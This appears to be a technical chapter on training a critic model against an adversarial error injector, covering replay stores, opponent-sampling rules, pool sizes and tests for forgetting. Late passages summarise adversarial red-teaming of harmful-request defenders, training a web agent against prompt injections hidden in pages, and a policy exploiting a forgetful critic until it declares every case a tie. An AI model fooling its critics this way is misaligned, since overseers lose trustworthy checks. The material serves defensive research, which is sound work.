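A critic that restarts every round can't forget in the usual sense, because it has no training from earlier rounds to overwrite. It learns old and new errors together. Repeated exposure to the same errors also doesn't build up across rounds, which makes a file of saved errors safer to reuse.

A critic restarted from the initial model can learn about past injectors only from their stored errors. If it trained only on the latest errors, it would immediately lose everything learned in earlier rounds, except what the initial model could already detect. Even when the training mixture includes an old kind of error, the critic can fail to learn it if its share is too small.

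Restarting also takes more compute. If each round adds one unit of data, continuing from the last critic on new data alone takes ten units of training over ten rounds, while restarting on everything so far takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. Kirchner and colleagues avoid this growth by keeping the total data per round constant, so they use fewer examples from each prover as the rounds go on.

Detectors of AI-generated images provide evidence on whether a restart is worthwhile. In *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025) ordered 36 image generators by release date and updated their detectors after every four. The scores below cover generators the detector had already been trained on. Each is the percentage chance that the detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image. DINOv2 is the strongest of the four networks they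 tried, and ResNet-50 is a smaller one.

| How the detector updates | DINOv2 | ResNet-50 | Average training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues, on all data so far | 99.3 | 92.0 | 100% |
| Restarts, on all data so far | 97.8 | 85.8 | 100% |
| Continues, on new data and 10,000 stored images | 98.1 | 86.8 | 30% |
| Continues, on new data only | 96.2 | 82.1 | 23% |

Restarting beat training on new data alone for all four networks. Keeping a modest store of old images took less than a third of the resources that restarting did. It also gave better results than restarting for three of the networks, although for ResNet-50 the gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

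The restarted detectors may have had too little training. They trained for one epoch on the accumulated data, whereas the others had already trained on the older images in earlier updates. In a separate test, Pellegrini and colleagues found that four epochs instead of one raised scores by an average of 3.6 points on generators the detectors had not yet seen. A developer who restarts a critic should probably plan for longer training, and one who can't train for longer has a decent case for continuing with replay.

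### Keeping only what the critic misses

A store can stay small if it drops whatever the learner has mastered. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds such a store for a model that writes code, while a second model reads each program and writes tests intended to make it fail. Like the critic, the code-writing model must keep up with an improving adversary without losing what it learned against earlier versions.

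The "Mistake Book" lists, for each programming question, the tests that the code writer has failed. Each test has a counter that goes up when the code fails the test and down when it passes. The test is removed when its counter reaches zero. When the question comes up again, the new programs are run on both the stored tests and new ones, and half of the code writer's reward depends on the stored tests.

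Wang, Yan and colleagues ran their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, with and without the book.

| Benchmark score of the code writer | With the book | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 72.69 | 69.66 |
| MBPP+ | 63.33 | 63.94 |
| BigCodeBench | 34.82 | 33.73 |
| Average | 56.95 | 55.78 |

They attribute the drop to forgetting. That is plausible, but the drop was measured on general coding benchmarks, not the old tests, and the book is used for more than replay. The test writer's reward depends on whether its new tests are harder than the stored ones, so removing the book also changes the test writer's training. The run was also short. At 256 questions per step, 111 steps cover the 9,688 questions about three times, so a stored test could help prevent forgetting on at most two later visits.

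The rule for dropping tests has a weakness that would show up in a longer run. A dropped test returns to the book only if the test writer happens to write it again and the code fails it. Similarly, wrong sums leave a critic's store once the critic has learned to catch them. By round three, the injector no longer plants wrong sums, so if the critic then forgets how to check them, nothing puts them back in the store, which was meant to guard against such forgetting.

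A safer rule is to move caught errors to an archive, test the critic on some of them every round, and return any that it misses. Yu and colleagues get a similar effect without a separate archive, in training a model to refuse harmful requests. Each stored attack has a label for its strategy and two counts, of successes and failures, which shrink at the start of every round. Translated to a critic with *m* misses and *k* catches on an error, the estimated chance of another miss is

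(1 + *m*) / (2 + *m* + *k*).

An error that the critic has caught eight times and never missed gets an estimated miss rate of 1/10. If the counts halve each round (an invented rate) and the critic doesn't see that error again, the estimate rises to 1/3 after three rounds. The old catches count for less each round, so the error gradually becomes worth testing again.

Storing misses also concentrates labelling mistakes. If 20 of 1,000 supposed errors are really correct work, a critic that catches 90% of real errors misses 98 of the other 980. If it rightly accepts 19 of the 20 mislabelled solutions, those count as misses too. Mislabelled solutions then make up 16% of the misses, up from 2% of the original file, and the critic could only clear them by wrongly flagging correct work. Wang, Yan and colleagues largely avoid this by running every test against a known correct program.

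*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) also trains a critic on the cases that fool it. This critic judges whether a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer, came from a given family of models or from a generator imitating them, not whether the trace contains errors. In each of five rounds, the generator writes 5,000 traces. The critic then trains on the traces that fooled it, and the rest serve as examples of what the generator should avoid.

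An independent AI judge rated the authenticity of the generator's traces from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.54 before the five rounds to 0.68 after them, compared with 0.66 for genuine traces. These ratings measure the generator's progress, not whether the critic could still spot the first round's imitations. The paper doesn't report whether traces from earlier rounds stay in the critic's training data, and it doesn't compare keeping them with dropping them. So it is an example of training on misses, but it provides no evidence for or against a historical pool.

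A single file of checked errors, with counts of the critic's catches and misses beside each one, can supply either the full set of errors or only the misses. Saving a 5 MB adapter from each round as well lets a developer generate more errors from that round's injector later. Keeping both the file and the adapters seems the sensible default, although nobody has compared the three kinds of store on a critic.

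### Admitting an error to the store

Before a planted error goes into the file, it should pass through three steps.

1. **Confirm that it is wrong.** The check must not depend on the critic. In *Code-A1*, a test with the wrong expected answer gets the right one from the reference program and stays in use. A failed insertion is just as easy to save: if the check shows that the altered solution is still correct, it can enter the store as correct work.
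2. **Remove duplicates.** Two copies of a problem with the same altered step are one item. The same mistake in two different problems should count as two, because the critic needs to recognise it in unfamiliar surroundings. A search for identical text will miss copies that differ only in wording, so it helps to compare the altered step and the final answer as well.
3. **Record the round and the type of error.** One of Kim and Lee's problems has a library lend 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, 168 in all. Before training, their sneaky model counted yesterday's books twice and answered 210. In round eight it left out the final addition and answered 126. The labels might be "round 0, counts a quantity twice" and "round 8, stops too early". The correct solution belongs in the same record, preferably in the same style, so that the critic can't tell the two apart by who wrote them.

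## Which past injectors to sample, and how many to keep

A developer who keeps past injectors has to decide how many errors each one contributes to a training batch. Most of the known rules for this come from game-playing systems that train against past opponents, and nobody has compared them on a critic. They are easy to adapt, because a rule needs only a list of opponents and, in some cases, the learner's win rate against each, which for a critic becomes its catch rate on each injector's errors.

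In the formulas below, *K* is the number of past injectors in the pool, *x*ᵢ is the critic's catch rate on errors from injector *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the share of the pool's errors that injector *i* supplies. All catch rates must be measured at the same false-alarm rate. A critic that flags everything has a catch rate of 1 against every injector, so its catch rates can't be used to rank them.

### Equal shares and recent windows

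The simplest rule gives every past injector the same share:

*w*ᵢ = 1/*K*.

Sampling all past injectors equally is the rule closest to fictitious play. Kirchner and colleagues give their past provers equal shares, which suits a verifier that restarts every round. If a critic trains continuously, equal shares in each round give it more total practice on the oldest injectors' errors. The first injector supplies all the errors in round one, half in round two and a third in round three. By the end of round 20 it has supplied 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6 rounds' worth, while the newest injector has supplied a twentieth of one round. The critic has then had about 72 times as much practice on the first injector's errors, which it probably finds easiest, as on the newest injector's.

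Sampling from a recent window shifts the balance towards newer opponents. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal et al., 2018) used this method to train simulated bodies to compete in games such as sumo wrestling. If the newest version of the opponent is number *v*, the rule draws evenly from versions δ*v* to *v*, where δ lies between 0 and 1. Setting δ to 0 uses the whole history, and setting it to 1 uses only the latest version. Of the several values compared in sumo, training against only the latest opponent did worst. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because one wrestler can get so far ahead early on that the other never recovers. The best window was different for a four-legged body and a humanoid one.

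I would not copy the window for a critic.

A critic still needs to catch easy mistakes because people and models keep making them, whereas a wrestler loses little by skipping opponents that could barely stand. With δ at 0.5, the window drops the injector of wrong sums as early as round three, when the critic may start to forget how to catch such errors.

### A fixed share for the newest opponent

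Another rule sets aside a fixed share of training for the current opponent and divides the rest among past ones. OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). RARO, a method that trains a critic alongside a reasoning model, takes half of the critic's examples from the current reasoning model and half from past versions.

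OpenAI did not divide the 20% evenly. Each past version had a quality score *s*ᵢ, which set its share:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ).

When the current agent beat version *i*, that version's score fell by 0.01/(*Kw*ᵢ). When the agent lost, the score stayed the same. A new version joined the pool every ten iterations, with a score equal to the highest already there.

Dividing by *w*ᵢ corrects for uneven sampling. A version that comes up half as often loses twice as much score per defeat, so on average how fast its score falls depends only on how often the agent beats it when they meet. A useful side effect is that a version that hasn't come up for a while keeps its score while the others fall, so its share rises until the agent meets it again.

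### Favouring the injectors that still get errors past

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, made the learner's win rate part of the formula. Vinyals and colleagues describe the method, prioritised sampling, in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019):

*w*ᵢ = *f*(*x*ᵢ) / Σ *f*(*x*ⱼ).

They used two versions of *f*. One is (1 − *x*)^*p*, which favours the opponents that beat the learner most often. Setting *p* to 0 gives equal shares, and a larger *p* puts more weight on the hardest opponents. The other is *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest at a win rate of one half and falls to zero at both ends, so it favours opponents near the learner's own level. For a critic, this version suits a pool with some very strong injectors, because if the critic misses an error on every attempt, every attempt gets the same reward and reinforcement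 learning has no signal to learn from.

AlphaStar's main agents played 35% of their games against their current selves and 50% against past players chosen by priority. The other 15% were against past versions they could no longer beat and exploiter agents, which train to find the main agents' weaknesses. DeepMind therefore addressed forgetting separately from the priority formula.

### What recent game players use

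Five projects from 2026 show the range of settings, but none trains a critic. Their learners play poker or fighting games, or control robots and drones.

*FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) trains players of a simple two-dimensional fighting game. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) trains three simulated drones to catch a fourth, which learns to escape. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) studies drone racing, and *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) studies two small poker games. The fifth project, by Rho and colleagues, studies robot games.

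| Project | Share of training against past opponents | Weighting within the pool | Pool size | Removal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and colleagues | 20% | (1 − *x*)^0.5 | 16 | A new checkpoint may replace a random old one |
| Gavin and Bronz | 50% | (1 − *x*)² | Grows during training | None described |
| Geles and colleagues | 75% own history, 25% fixed opponents | *k*^0.9 for the *k*th checkpoint saved | About 55, plus 20 fixed opponents | None described |
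| Rho and colleagues | 40%, or 70% in boxing | Equal | About 35 by the end, or 70 in boxing | None described |
| Murgoci and colleagues | Not given | Not given | League of 5 or 8, a buffer of 25 in the larger game, and 7 or 8 fixed weak opponents | A higher-rated newcomer replaces the league's lowest-rated member |

The figures for Rho and colleagues come from their list of settings, where the latest opponent gets 30% of training in boxing. This conflicts with their main text, where the latest opponent gets 60 to 80% in every game.

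Weighting by age can also mean that the oldest opponents are rarely sampled. With 55 checkpoints, the rule used by Geles and colleagues gives the newest about 3.4% of the draws from the agent's own history and the oldest about 0.09%. They chose the rule so that the learner would meet stronger opponents as training went on, but still have a small chance of meeting early ones to prevent forgetting.

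Gavin and Bronz's drone-chase experiment gives the strongest evidence for training against a pool. They trained one team of pursuers against prioritised past opponents and another against only the latest evader, then ran 10,000 episodes for each pairing. "Catch rate" here means how often the pursuers physically caught the evader.

| Evader | Catch rate of pool-trained pursuers | Catch rate of latest-only pursuers |
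|---|---|---|
| Follows fixed rules | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Trained against rule-following pursuers | 91.3% | 62.5% |
| Trained against the latest pursuers only | 93.3% | 50.9% |
| Trained with a pool, but with coarser controls | 76.9% | 49.4% |
| Trained with a pool | 88.4% | 22.5% |

The pool-trained pursuers did better against every evader, including the one trained alongside the latest-only pursuers. But the experiment both added past opponents and prioritized hard ones, so sampling all past opponents equally might have worked just as well.

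The fighting game gives a weaker result. McDonald and colleagues trained one set of players with a pool and another with the same listed settings but no pool. The pool-trained players did better when the two sets played each other. The researchers then trained fresh opponents to beat each finished player, which is closer to what an injector does, and found no statistically significant difference between the two sets. They also warn that they tuned all their methods only lightly.

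Geles and colleagues tested the effect of training against the 20 fixed opponents. Four of these fly for speed and can't see other drones. The other 16 are copies of four drones that trained together, saved at various stages of training. In simulated races against a mixture of opponents, drones that trained only against their own past versions completed about 80% of the course on average. Adding the fixed opponents raised completion and cut the average lap from 5.06 to 4.96 seconds. The test somewhat favoured the drones trained with the fixed opponents, because some of the opponents in the test came from the same two kinds of training as the fixed ones.

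Four drones that Geles and colleagues trained together avoided one another almost perfectly. When copies of one of these drones raced each other, the completion rate fell to about 60%, compared with about 90% for drones trained against their own past versions. A critic could likewise adapt to its current injector and look much better during training than it is.

Murgoci and colleagues report that, in the larger of the two poker games, their full system won about twice as much per hand from weak opponents as a version trained only in the league. The full system also practises against weak opponents and has a memory of earlier hands, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the buffer of past checkpoints. Rho and colleagues tested neither the share of past opponents nor the size of the pool.

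### Five injectors under each rule

Suppose a batch contains 400 planted errors, 200 from the current injector and 200 from a pool of five past injectors. The critic catches 98% of the oldest injector's errors but only 55% of the newest one's. The numbers are invented, but the shares follow from the formulas.

| Past injector | Catch rate | Equal shares | (1 − *x*)^0.5 | 1 − *x* | (1 − *x*)² | *x*(1 − *x*) |
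|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 0.98 | 20% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 20% | 11.3% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 20% | 19.7% | 15.5% | 7.1% | 19.6% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 20% | 27.8% | 30.9% | 28.3% | 32.2% |
| 5 (newest) | 0.55 | 20% | 34.0% | 46.4% | 63.7% | 38.0% |

The oldest injector supplies 40 errors per batch under equal shares, 14 under the square root, and 4 under 1 − *x*. Under the square, it supplies one error every four batches.

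That would be fine if the catch rates stayed accurate. Suppose the critic starts to forget and its true catch rate on the oldest injector's errors falls to 0.70. With the correct figure, the squared rule would raise that injector's share from 0.1% to 22%, as a developer would want. But if the catch rates come from training batches, the recorded figure stays near 0.98 until enough new errors arrive to change it. Measuring a catch rate of 0.70 to within about 13 percentage points takes 50 errors, which take 200 batches to collect at one error every four batches.

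The drop isn't visible in the reward curve either, because a fall of 0.28 in the catch rate on 0.1% of the pool's errors lowers the average reward on the pool by less than 0.0004.

Chance can make this worse. A critic with a true catch rate of 0.98 has a 36% chance of catching 50 errors in a row. The recorded catch rate is then 1, and (1 − *x*)^*p* is zero for any positive *p*, so the injector drops out of training and nothing in the formula brings it back. With the estimate that Yu and colleagues use for stored attacks, 50 catches and no misses give an estimated miss rate of 1/52 instead of zero.

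### A minimum share for each injector

To keep the estimates fresh, a developer can decide how many errors to see from each injector and how often. If the critic should read at least *n* errors from every injector in every *T* batches, and each batch holds *B* errors from the pool, then

*w*ᵢ ≥ *n* / (*TB*).

If each injector must supply at least 50 errors every 10 batches, and each batch has 200 pool errors, the minimum share is 2.5%. The squared rule puts the two oldest injectors below this minimum, and the 1 − *x* rule puts only the oldest below it.

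A simple way to guarantee a minimum is to divide part of the pool equally and the rest by priority:

*w*ᵢ = (1 − γ) *f*(*x*ᵢ) / Σ *f*(*x*ⱼ) + γ/*K*.

*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of this form, with γ at 0.2, to choose training instructions for language models. The formula comes from EXP3, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs change over time. It is needed there for much the same reason as in critic training, because an instruction or injector that teaches a model nothing now may become useful later.

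With γ at 0.2 and five injectors, each supplies at least 4% of the errors. Under the squared rule, the oldest injector's share rises from 0.1% to 4.1%, or about 8 errors per batch, so collecting 50 of its errors takes about 6 batches instead of 200. Most of the reallocated share comes from the newest injector, which falls from 63.7% to 55.0%.

McDonald and colleagues keep their win-rate estimates current in another way, by playing separate evaluation games against the stored opponents each time they save a checkpoint. For a critic, this would mean a regular test on errors from every past injector. Such a test detects forgetting sooner than the squared rule alone, but it gives the critic no practice between tests, so an old skill can still fade before the sampler responds. A minimum share provides that practice, and the two methods take little enough compute to use together.

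Nobody has measured how large the minimum share must be to stop a critic from forgetting. Sheikh's reasoning model kept its skill when the original solutions made up 6.25% of a later training stage, but that share covered all the old material together and involved only one skill.

### A perfect critic that scores 0.8

Prioritised sampling assumes that a missed error is a real error. Suppose 20% of one injector's "errors" are correct work that slipped through the validity check. A perfect critic flags the real errors and accepts the rest, so its recorded catch rate is 0.8, and it could raise that rate only by flagging correct work.

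As the critic improves on the other injectors, the mislabelled one takes up more of the pool. If the critic reaches a catch rate of 0.98 on each of the other four, the mislabelled injector gets 44% of the pool under the square-root rule, 71% under 1 − *x* and 96% under the squared rule. Using *x*(1 − *x*) barely helps, at 67%. Under the squared rule, about 192 of the 200 pool errors come from the mislabelled injector. About 38 of those are correct solutions, and rewarding the critic for flagging them trains it to raise false alarms.

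The minimum share doesn't prevent this, though a cap on any one injector's share would limit the damage. The warning sign is that the catch rate stays flat however many of that injector's errors the critic reads. Real but very difficult errors can produce the same pattern, so the developer has to re-check some of the misses. If the critic really is perfect, re-checking ten would make the problem obvious, because every miss would be a labelling mistake.

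Once the developer has an estimate of the mislabelled share *m*, the true catch rate follows. The recorded rate is

*x* = (1 − *m*)*c* + *mf*,

where *c* is the catch rate on real errors and *f* is the false-alarm rate on the correct work among them. Rearranging gives

*c* = (*x* − *mf*) / (1 − *m*),

which is 1 in this example. The sampler should use *c* to set priorities, and the mislabelled solutions should go back into training as correct work.

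Gavin and Bronz faced a similar problem in the drone chase. An evader that crashes hasn't been caught, so a plain catch rate would make a clumsy evader look hard to beat. They count an evader's crash as a complete success for the pursuers, which lowers that evader's priority. A failed insertion is the injector's equivalent of a crash and should never count as a miss by the critic.

### Choosing opponents for language models

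Hahn and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent and the size of the pool, using language models. Two models answer the same instruction, the other models in the pool score the answers, and all of them train on the results. The pool contains different models that learn together, not past checkpoints of one model.

Each model has a reputation, a rating that changes after every contest. By default, the method starts with badly mismatched pairs and moves towards evenly matched ones. Hahn and colleagues compared this with three alternatives on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, using a pool of eight models. The reverse schedule scored 0.878, and the default scored 0.865. Of the two rules without a schedule, "lowest_diff" scored 0.875 and "highest_diff" scored 0.861. They suggest that "highest_diff" gave models too many very hard opponents. The single-model baseline scored 0.857.

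These scores are poor evidence for any of the rules. The three alternatives ran for two iterations and the default for eight, so Hahn and colleagues say the results aren't directly comparable. The spread, 0.017, is also smaller than the margin of error of about 0.02 that they report for MATH scores elsewhere. In the main results, the same pool scored 0.884 with one training method and 0.889 with another, so whatever makes those scores differ from the 0.865 matters more than the choice of opponent.

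They report 0.875 with a pool of four models, 0.880 with six and 0.865 with eight. They suggest that a very large pool dilutes the competition each model receives, but the differences are again within the margin of error. Dilution also means something different for a pool of past injectors, because a ninth checkpoint may plant nearly the same errors as the eighth, whereas a ninth model would be a new competitor with its own strengths.

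### When to save an injector

Game projects usually save checkpoints on a fixed schedule. McDonald and colleagues save about 40 over a run, Geles and colleagues about 55, and Rho and colleagues 35 or 70. For critic training that works in rounds, the obvious schedule is to save one injector per round, but that may be too few if the rounds are long. Juneja and colleagues' injector went through three kinds of error on the die problem within 3,000 training steps, and a single checkpoint at the end might have kept only the last.

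The alternative is to save an injector only when it passes a test. Gavin and Bronz save a policy once its score against the whole opposing pool exceeds a threshold. In *PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), language models write game-playing programs, and a program joins the pool when it wins 60% of its games against those already there. An injector could qualify when the critic misses a fixed share of its valid errors.

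Admitting only injectors that fool the critic keeps the pool small, but it selects for strength alone. It would reject an injector that plants an unusual error the critic happens to catch, and admit one that repeats last round's successful trick. Saving injectors on a schedule and removing near-duplicates later seems safer for training a critic, especially when each injector's adapter takes up only a few megabytes.

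### When to drop one

Developers have to drop old injectors because each batch holds a limited number of errors, not because of disk space. The table below uses the same 200 pool errors per batch and divides 20% of them (40 errors) equally among the injectors to set each one's minimum share.

| Past injectors in the pool | Errors per batch from each, with equal shares | Errors per batch from each, at the minimum share | Batches needed for 50 errors at the minimum share |
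|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 8 | 7 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 25 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.8 | 63 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.2 | 250 |

Rearranging the formula for the minimum share gives the largest pool that still meets the target:

*K* ≤ γ*TB*/*n*.

If each injector must supply at least 50 errors every 10 batches, the pool can hold at most 8 injectors when γ is 0.2, or 40 when all injectors are sampled equally. A developer who wants a larger pool has to raise γ, enlarge the batch or accept slower measurements.

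Memory also limits how many injectors can run at once. Rho and colleagues work around this limit by dividing 4,096 parallel games into as many as ten groups, giving each group one frozen opponent, and drawing new opponents every 200 updates. A critic's developer could likewise load a few old injectors at a time and rotate them, as long as each one returns before the critic loses the ability to find that injector's errors.

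The removal rule matters more for a critic than for a game player. In the poker league of Murgoci and colleagues, the lowest-rated member leaves when a stronger one arrives. Applied to injectors, that rule would discard those whose errors the critic now catches, which are the easy errors the pool is meant to preserve. Murgoci and colleagues add a buffer of past checkpoints and fixed weak opponents so that their player also meets flawed play. Dropping injectors by age has the same drawback as sampling only from a recent window.

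McDonald and colleagues use reservoir sampling, which removes checkpoints without regard to strength or age. Once the 16 slots are full, the *n*th checkpoint enters with probability 16/*n* and replaces one chosen at random. After 40 checkpoints, each one from first to last has a 40% chance of being in the pool, so the pool remains an even sample of the whole run. When training a critic, a 60% chance of losing the first injector is uncomfortably high, and it would be reasonable to always keep the first one or two and use reservoir sampling for the rest.

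A developer can also test whether an injector is redundant by pausing the critic's training on its errors for a few rounds, while still testing the critic regularly on a separate set of them. If the catch rate holds, other injectors are providing the same practice and the slot is free. If it falls, the developer can put the injector back in the pool, which is easy if its adapter is still on disk.

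## Testing whether the critic has forgotten earlier errors

To test whether a critic has forgotten earlier errors, a developer has to save both the critic and the injector at the end of every round. Each saved critic then judges held-out errors (ones no critic has trained on) from each saved injector. The developer records the catch rates in a table, all measured at the same false-alarm rate (5% in this invented example).

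| | Errors from injector 1 | Errors from injector 2 | Errors from injector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic after round 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Critic after round 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Critic after round 3 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Each column shows how successive critics perform on one set of errors, so forgetting appears as a catch rate that falls down the column. A developer who tests each critic only against its own round's injector sees catch rates of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85, which look steady. Averaging each row also hides the forgetting, because the average rises from 0.68 in round two to 0.75 in round three while the catch rate on the oldest errors drops from 0.80 to 0.62.

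A single figure for forgetting compares the last critic with the best earlier one. For each earlier injector *k*, let *b*ₖ be the highest catch rate that any earlier critic reached on its errors, and *e*ₖ the last critic's catch rate on the same errors. After *T* rounds,

*F* = Σ (*b*ₖ − *e*ₖ) / (*T* − 1),

where the sum runs over injectors 1 to *T* − 1. The newest injector stays out because no earlier critic trained on its errors. Here the peaks are 0.90 and 0.88 and the final rates are 0.62 and 0.78, so the losses are 0.28 and 0.10, and *F* is 0.19.

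*F* can be misleading on its own. A critic whose catch rate on old errors rose to 0.60 and stayed there has an *F* of zero, yet it is worse than the critic in the table. Reports of *F* should therefore include the final catch rates.

The figure also tends to be too high, because the best of several noisy measurements usually overstates the true value. Suppose a critic's true catch rate on some injector's errors is always 0.90, and the developer measures it ten times, using 100 new errors each time. The best of the ten results will average about 0.94 or 0.95, so a critic that forgot nothing will seem to have lost four or five points. Using the same test errors for every critic removes much of this bias. The developer can also choose the peak using one half of the errors and measure the loss on the other half.

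Twenty rounds give 400 critic-injector pairs. In 190 of them, the critic is older than the injector, and the results mostly show whether the injectors are getting harder. Testing the other 210 pairs on 200 errors each requires 42,000 verdicts.

### Keeping the comparison fair

A change in the critic's false-alarm rate between rounds can hide forgetting. Suppose the round-three critic flags 15% of correct work instead of 5%. Its catch rate on the oldest errors might then be 0.80 instead of 0.62, hiding most of the forgetting even though the critic is no better at checking sums. If the critic instead becomes less likely to flag any work, its catch rates fall on old and new errors alike, and the developer may mistake this for forgetting.

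The developer can fix this by giving every saved critic its own threshold. All the critics score the same set of correct solutions, and the developer sets each critic's threshold so that it flags 5% of them. If a critic answers only "correct" or "incorrect", the developer can run it several times on each solution and use the share of "incorrect" answers as its score. With 1,000 correct solutions, the 5% false-alarm rate is accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

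Some of the correct solutions in the test should be error-free rewrites by the injectors themselves. If a critic flags 5% of textbook solutions but 30% of injector 1's error-free rewrites, part of its success against injector 1 comes from recognising that injector's style.

The test also needs problems the critic hasn't seen. A critic that has often seen 33 as the answer to a problem about counting multiples of 4 or 6 can reject 35 without doing the arithmetic. The developer should therefore set some problems aside before round one and keep them out of all injector and critic training. A developer who saves only files of the injectors' output, not their weights, must have each injector plant errors in the reserved problems before its weights are lost.

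Splitting the results by error type matters because most injectors plant more than one. Injector 2's errors might be 80% omitted cases and 20% wrong sums. The fall from 0.88 to 0.78 could then look like this:

| Type of error | Share of injector 2's errors | Best earlier catch rate | Final catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted case | 80% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wrong sum | 20% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| All | 100% | 0.88 | 0.78 |

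The modest overall loss of 0.10 comes from a loss of 0.50 on one basic skill, catching wrong sums. But measuring small groups accurately takes more test errors. If the cell holds 200 errors, only 40 are wrong sums, and the score of 0.30 on them has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

### A critic that gave up and called everything a tie

Researchers saw this kind of forgetting earlier in generative adversarial networks, where a generator makes fake images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) cite Liang and Carin (2018) and Thanh-Tung and Tran (2020) for the observation that discriminators often forget as the generator cycles among kinds of output. Their method, RARO, splits the critic's examples evenly between old and new, as the image refiner's buffer did. They also tested it without the old examples.

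RARO trains one language model as both a policy, which answers questions, and a critic. The critic reads an expert's answer and a policy answer to the same question, then either chooses the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. In the experiments on DeepMath, a collection of maths problems, the critic's reward is 1 for choosing the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for choosing the policy's. The policy's reward is 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

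The old examples come from a buffer that keeps every past pair of expert and policy answers. The critic judges these pairs again, so training uses no outdated verdicts.

Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 training steps, and the critic eventually answered "tie" every time. Cai and colleagues explain that the policy cycled through patterns that fooled the critic for a while, exploiting its forgetfulness. A critic that picks the expert's answer with probability *p* gets an average reward of *p* for choosing and 0.55 for declaring a tie, so once *p* falls below 0.55, it gets more reward by always declaring a tie. The policy then gets 0.6 for every answer, good or bad, and has nothing to learn from. In the full method the critic also declares many ties, about 70% after the first 150 steps, but the remaining verdicts still give the policy a training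 signal.

The researchers also removed the other main components one at a time, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Version of RARO | Policy's accuracy on DeepMath |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives a verdict without reasoning first | 35.9% |
| No buffer | 35.4% |

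Removing the buffer did the most damage, though two other versions come within the margin of error of about two points. It left the policy at 35.4%, no better than ordinary supervised training on the expert answers, which reached 35.7%. The 5.9-point drop is probably too large to be due to the choice of the 635 test problems. But the margins come from resampling those problems, so they don't cover variation between training runs. Cai and colleagues pick the checkpoint with the best validation score for each method. If they did so here, the 35.4% is the score of the policy's best checkpoint, not its score at the end of the collapsed run.

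This is the most direct evidence that a critic needs its opponent's history, but it falls well short of a test of error-finding. RARO's critic separates expert answers from model answers, and it may recognize a model's answer even when that answer is correct. The reported accuracy is the policy's, not the critic's. Nobody ran the saved critics on old answers, so the forgetting is only inferred from the reward curve, though the inference is natural because the buffer removed the oscillation. Cai and colleagues report no share of old answers other than one half, so a tenth might have worked as well.

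A buffer does not guarantee stability either. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with one to write poems, both rewards oscillated. The validation score also oscillated, although it rose overall. Cai and colleagues ask whether some of this oscillation reflects real ambiguity, since a good poem can take many forms. That explanation would not apply to arithmetic errors.

### Defenders tested against earlier attackers

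Yu and colleagues' work on harmful requests comes closer to the table at the start of this section, because they ran saved versions of their defender against saved versions of the attacker. When both came from the same round, 1.56 to 3.44% of attacks succeeded. Against attackers from earlier rounds, no defender failed more than 1.88% of the time, so the defenders had kept what they learned.

That grid describes the full system, which draws a third of each defender batch from its pool of past attacks. When the researchers removed the pool, early attacks succeeded 3.4 times as often as against the full system. The attacker still covered 99.1% of the 120 strategy categories, so a narrower attacker can't explain the loss. The ratio doesn't show how serious the forgetting was, because 3.4% against 1% and 34% against 10% would both produce it. Even so, the experiment measured how removing a pool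 from adversarial training affects defense against old attacks, a comparison that is missing for critics.

The pool achieved this despite discarding attacks fairly quickly. It can drop an attack after as few as two replays in which all four of the defender's responses are safe. This suggests that a pool need not keep every old example, at least over a run of this length.

Yu and colleagues also found that, on 600 harmful prompts, the fully trained attacker succeeded against its paired defender 5.33% of the time, while a base model with no attack training succeeded 10.33% of the time. They take the attacker's low rate as a sign of a strong defence. It also means that the defender was weaker against an untrained opponent, which had never contributed to its pool, than against the one it had trained with. This isn't evidence of forgetting, because nothing shows that an earlier defender did better.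 But a critic could have the same gap, so the table should have an extra column for errors from the injector before any training.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a web-browsing agent to ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages. To prevent cycling, the agent trains against attackers sampled uniformly from all past checkpoints, while the attacker trains only against the newest agent. The paper's main comparisons are with the original model and with agents trained through automated red-teaming, and neither isolates the effect of the old checkpoints.

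### Does reinforcement learning forget enough to matter?

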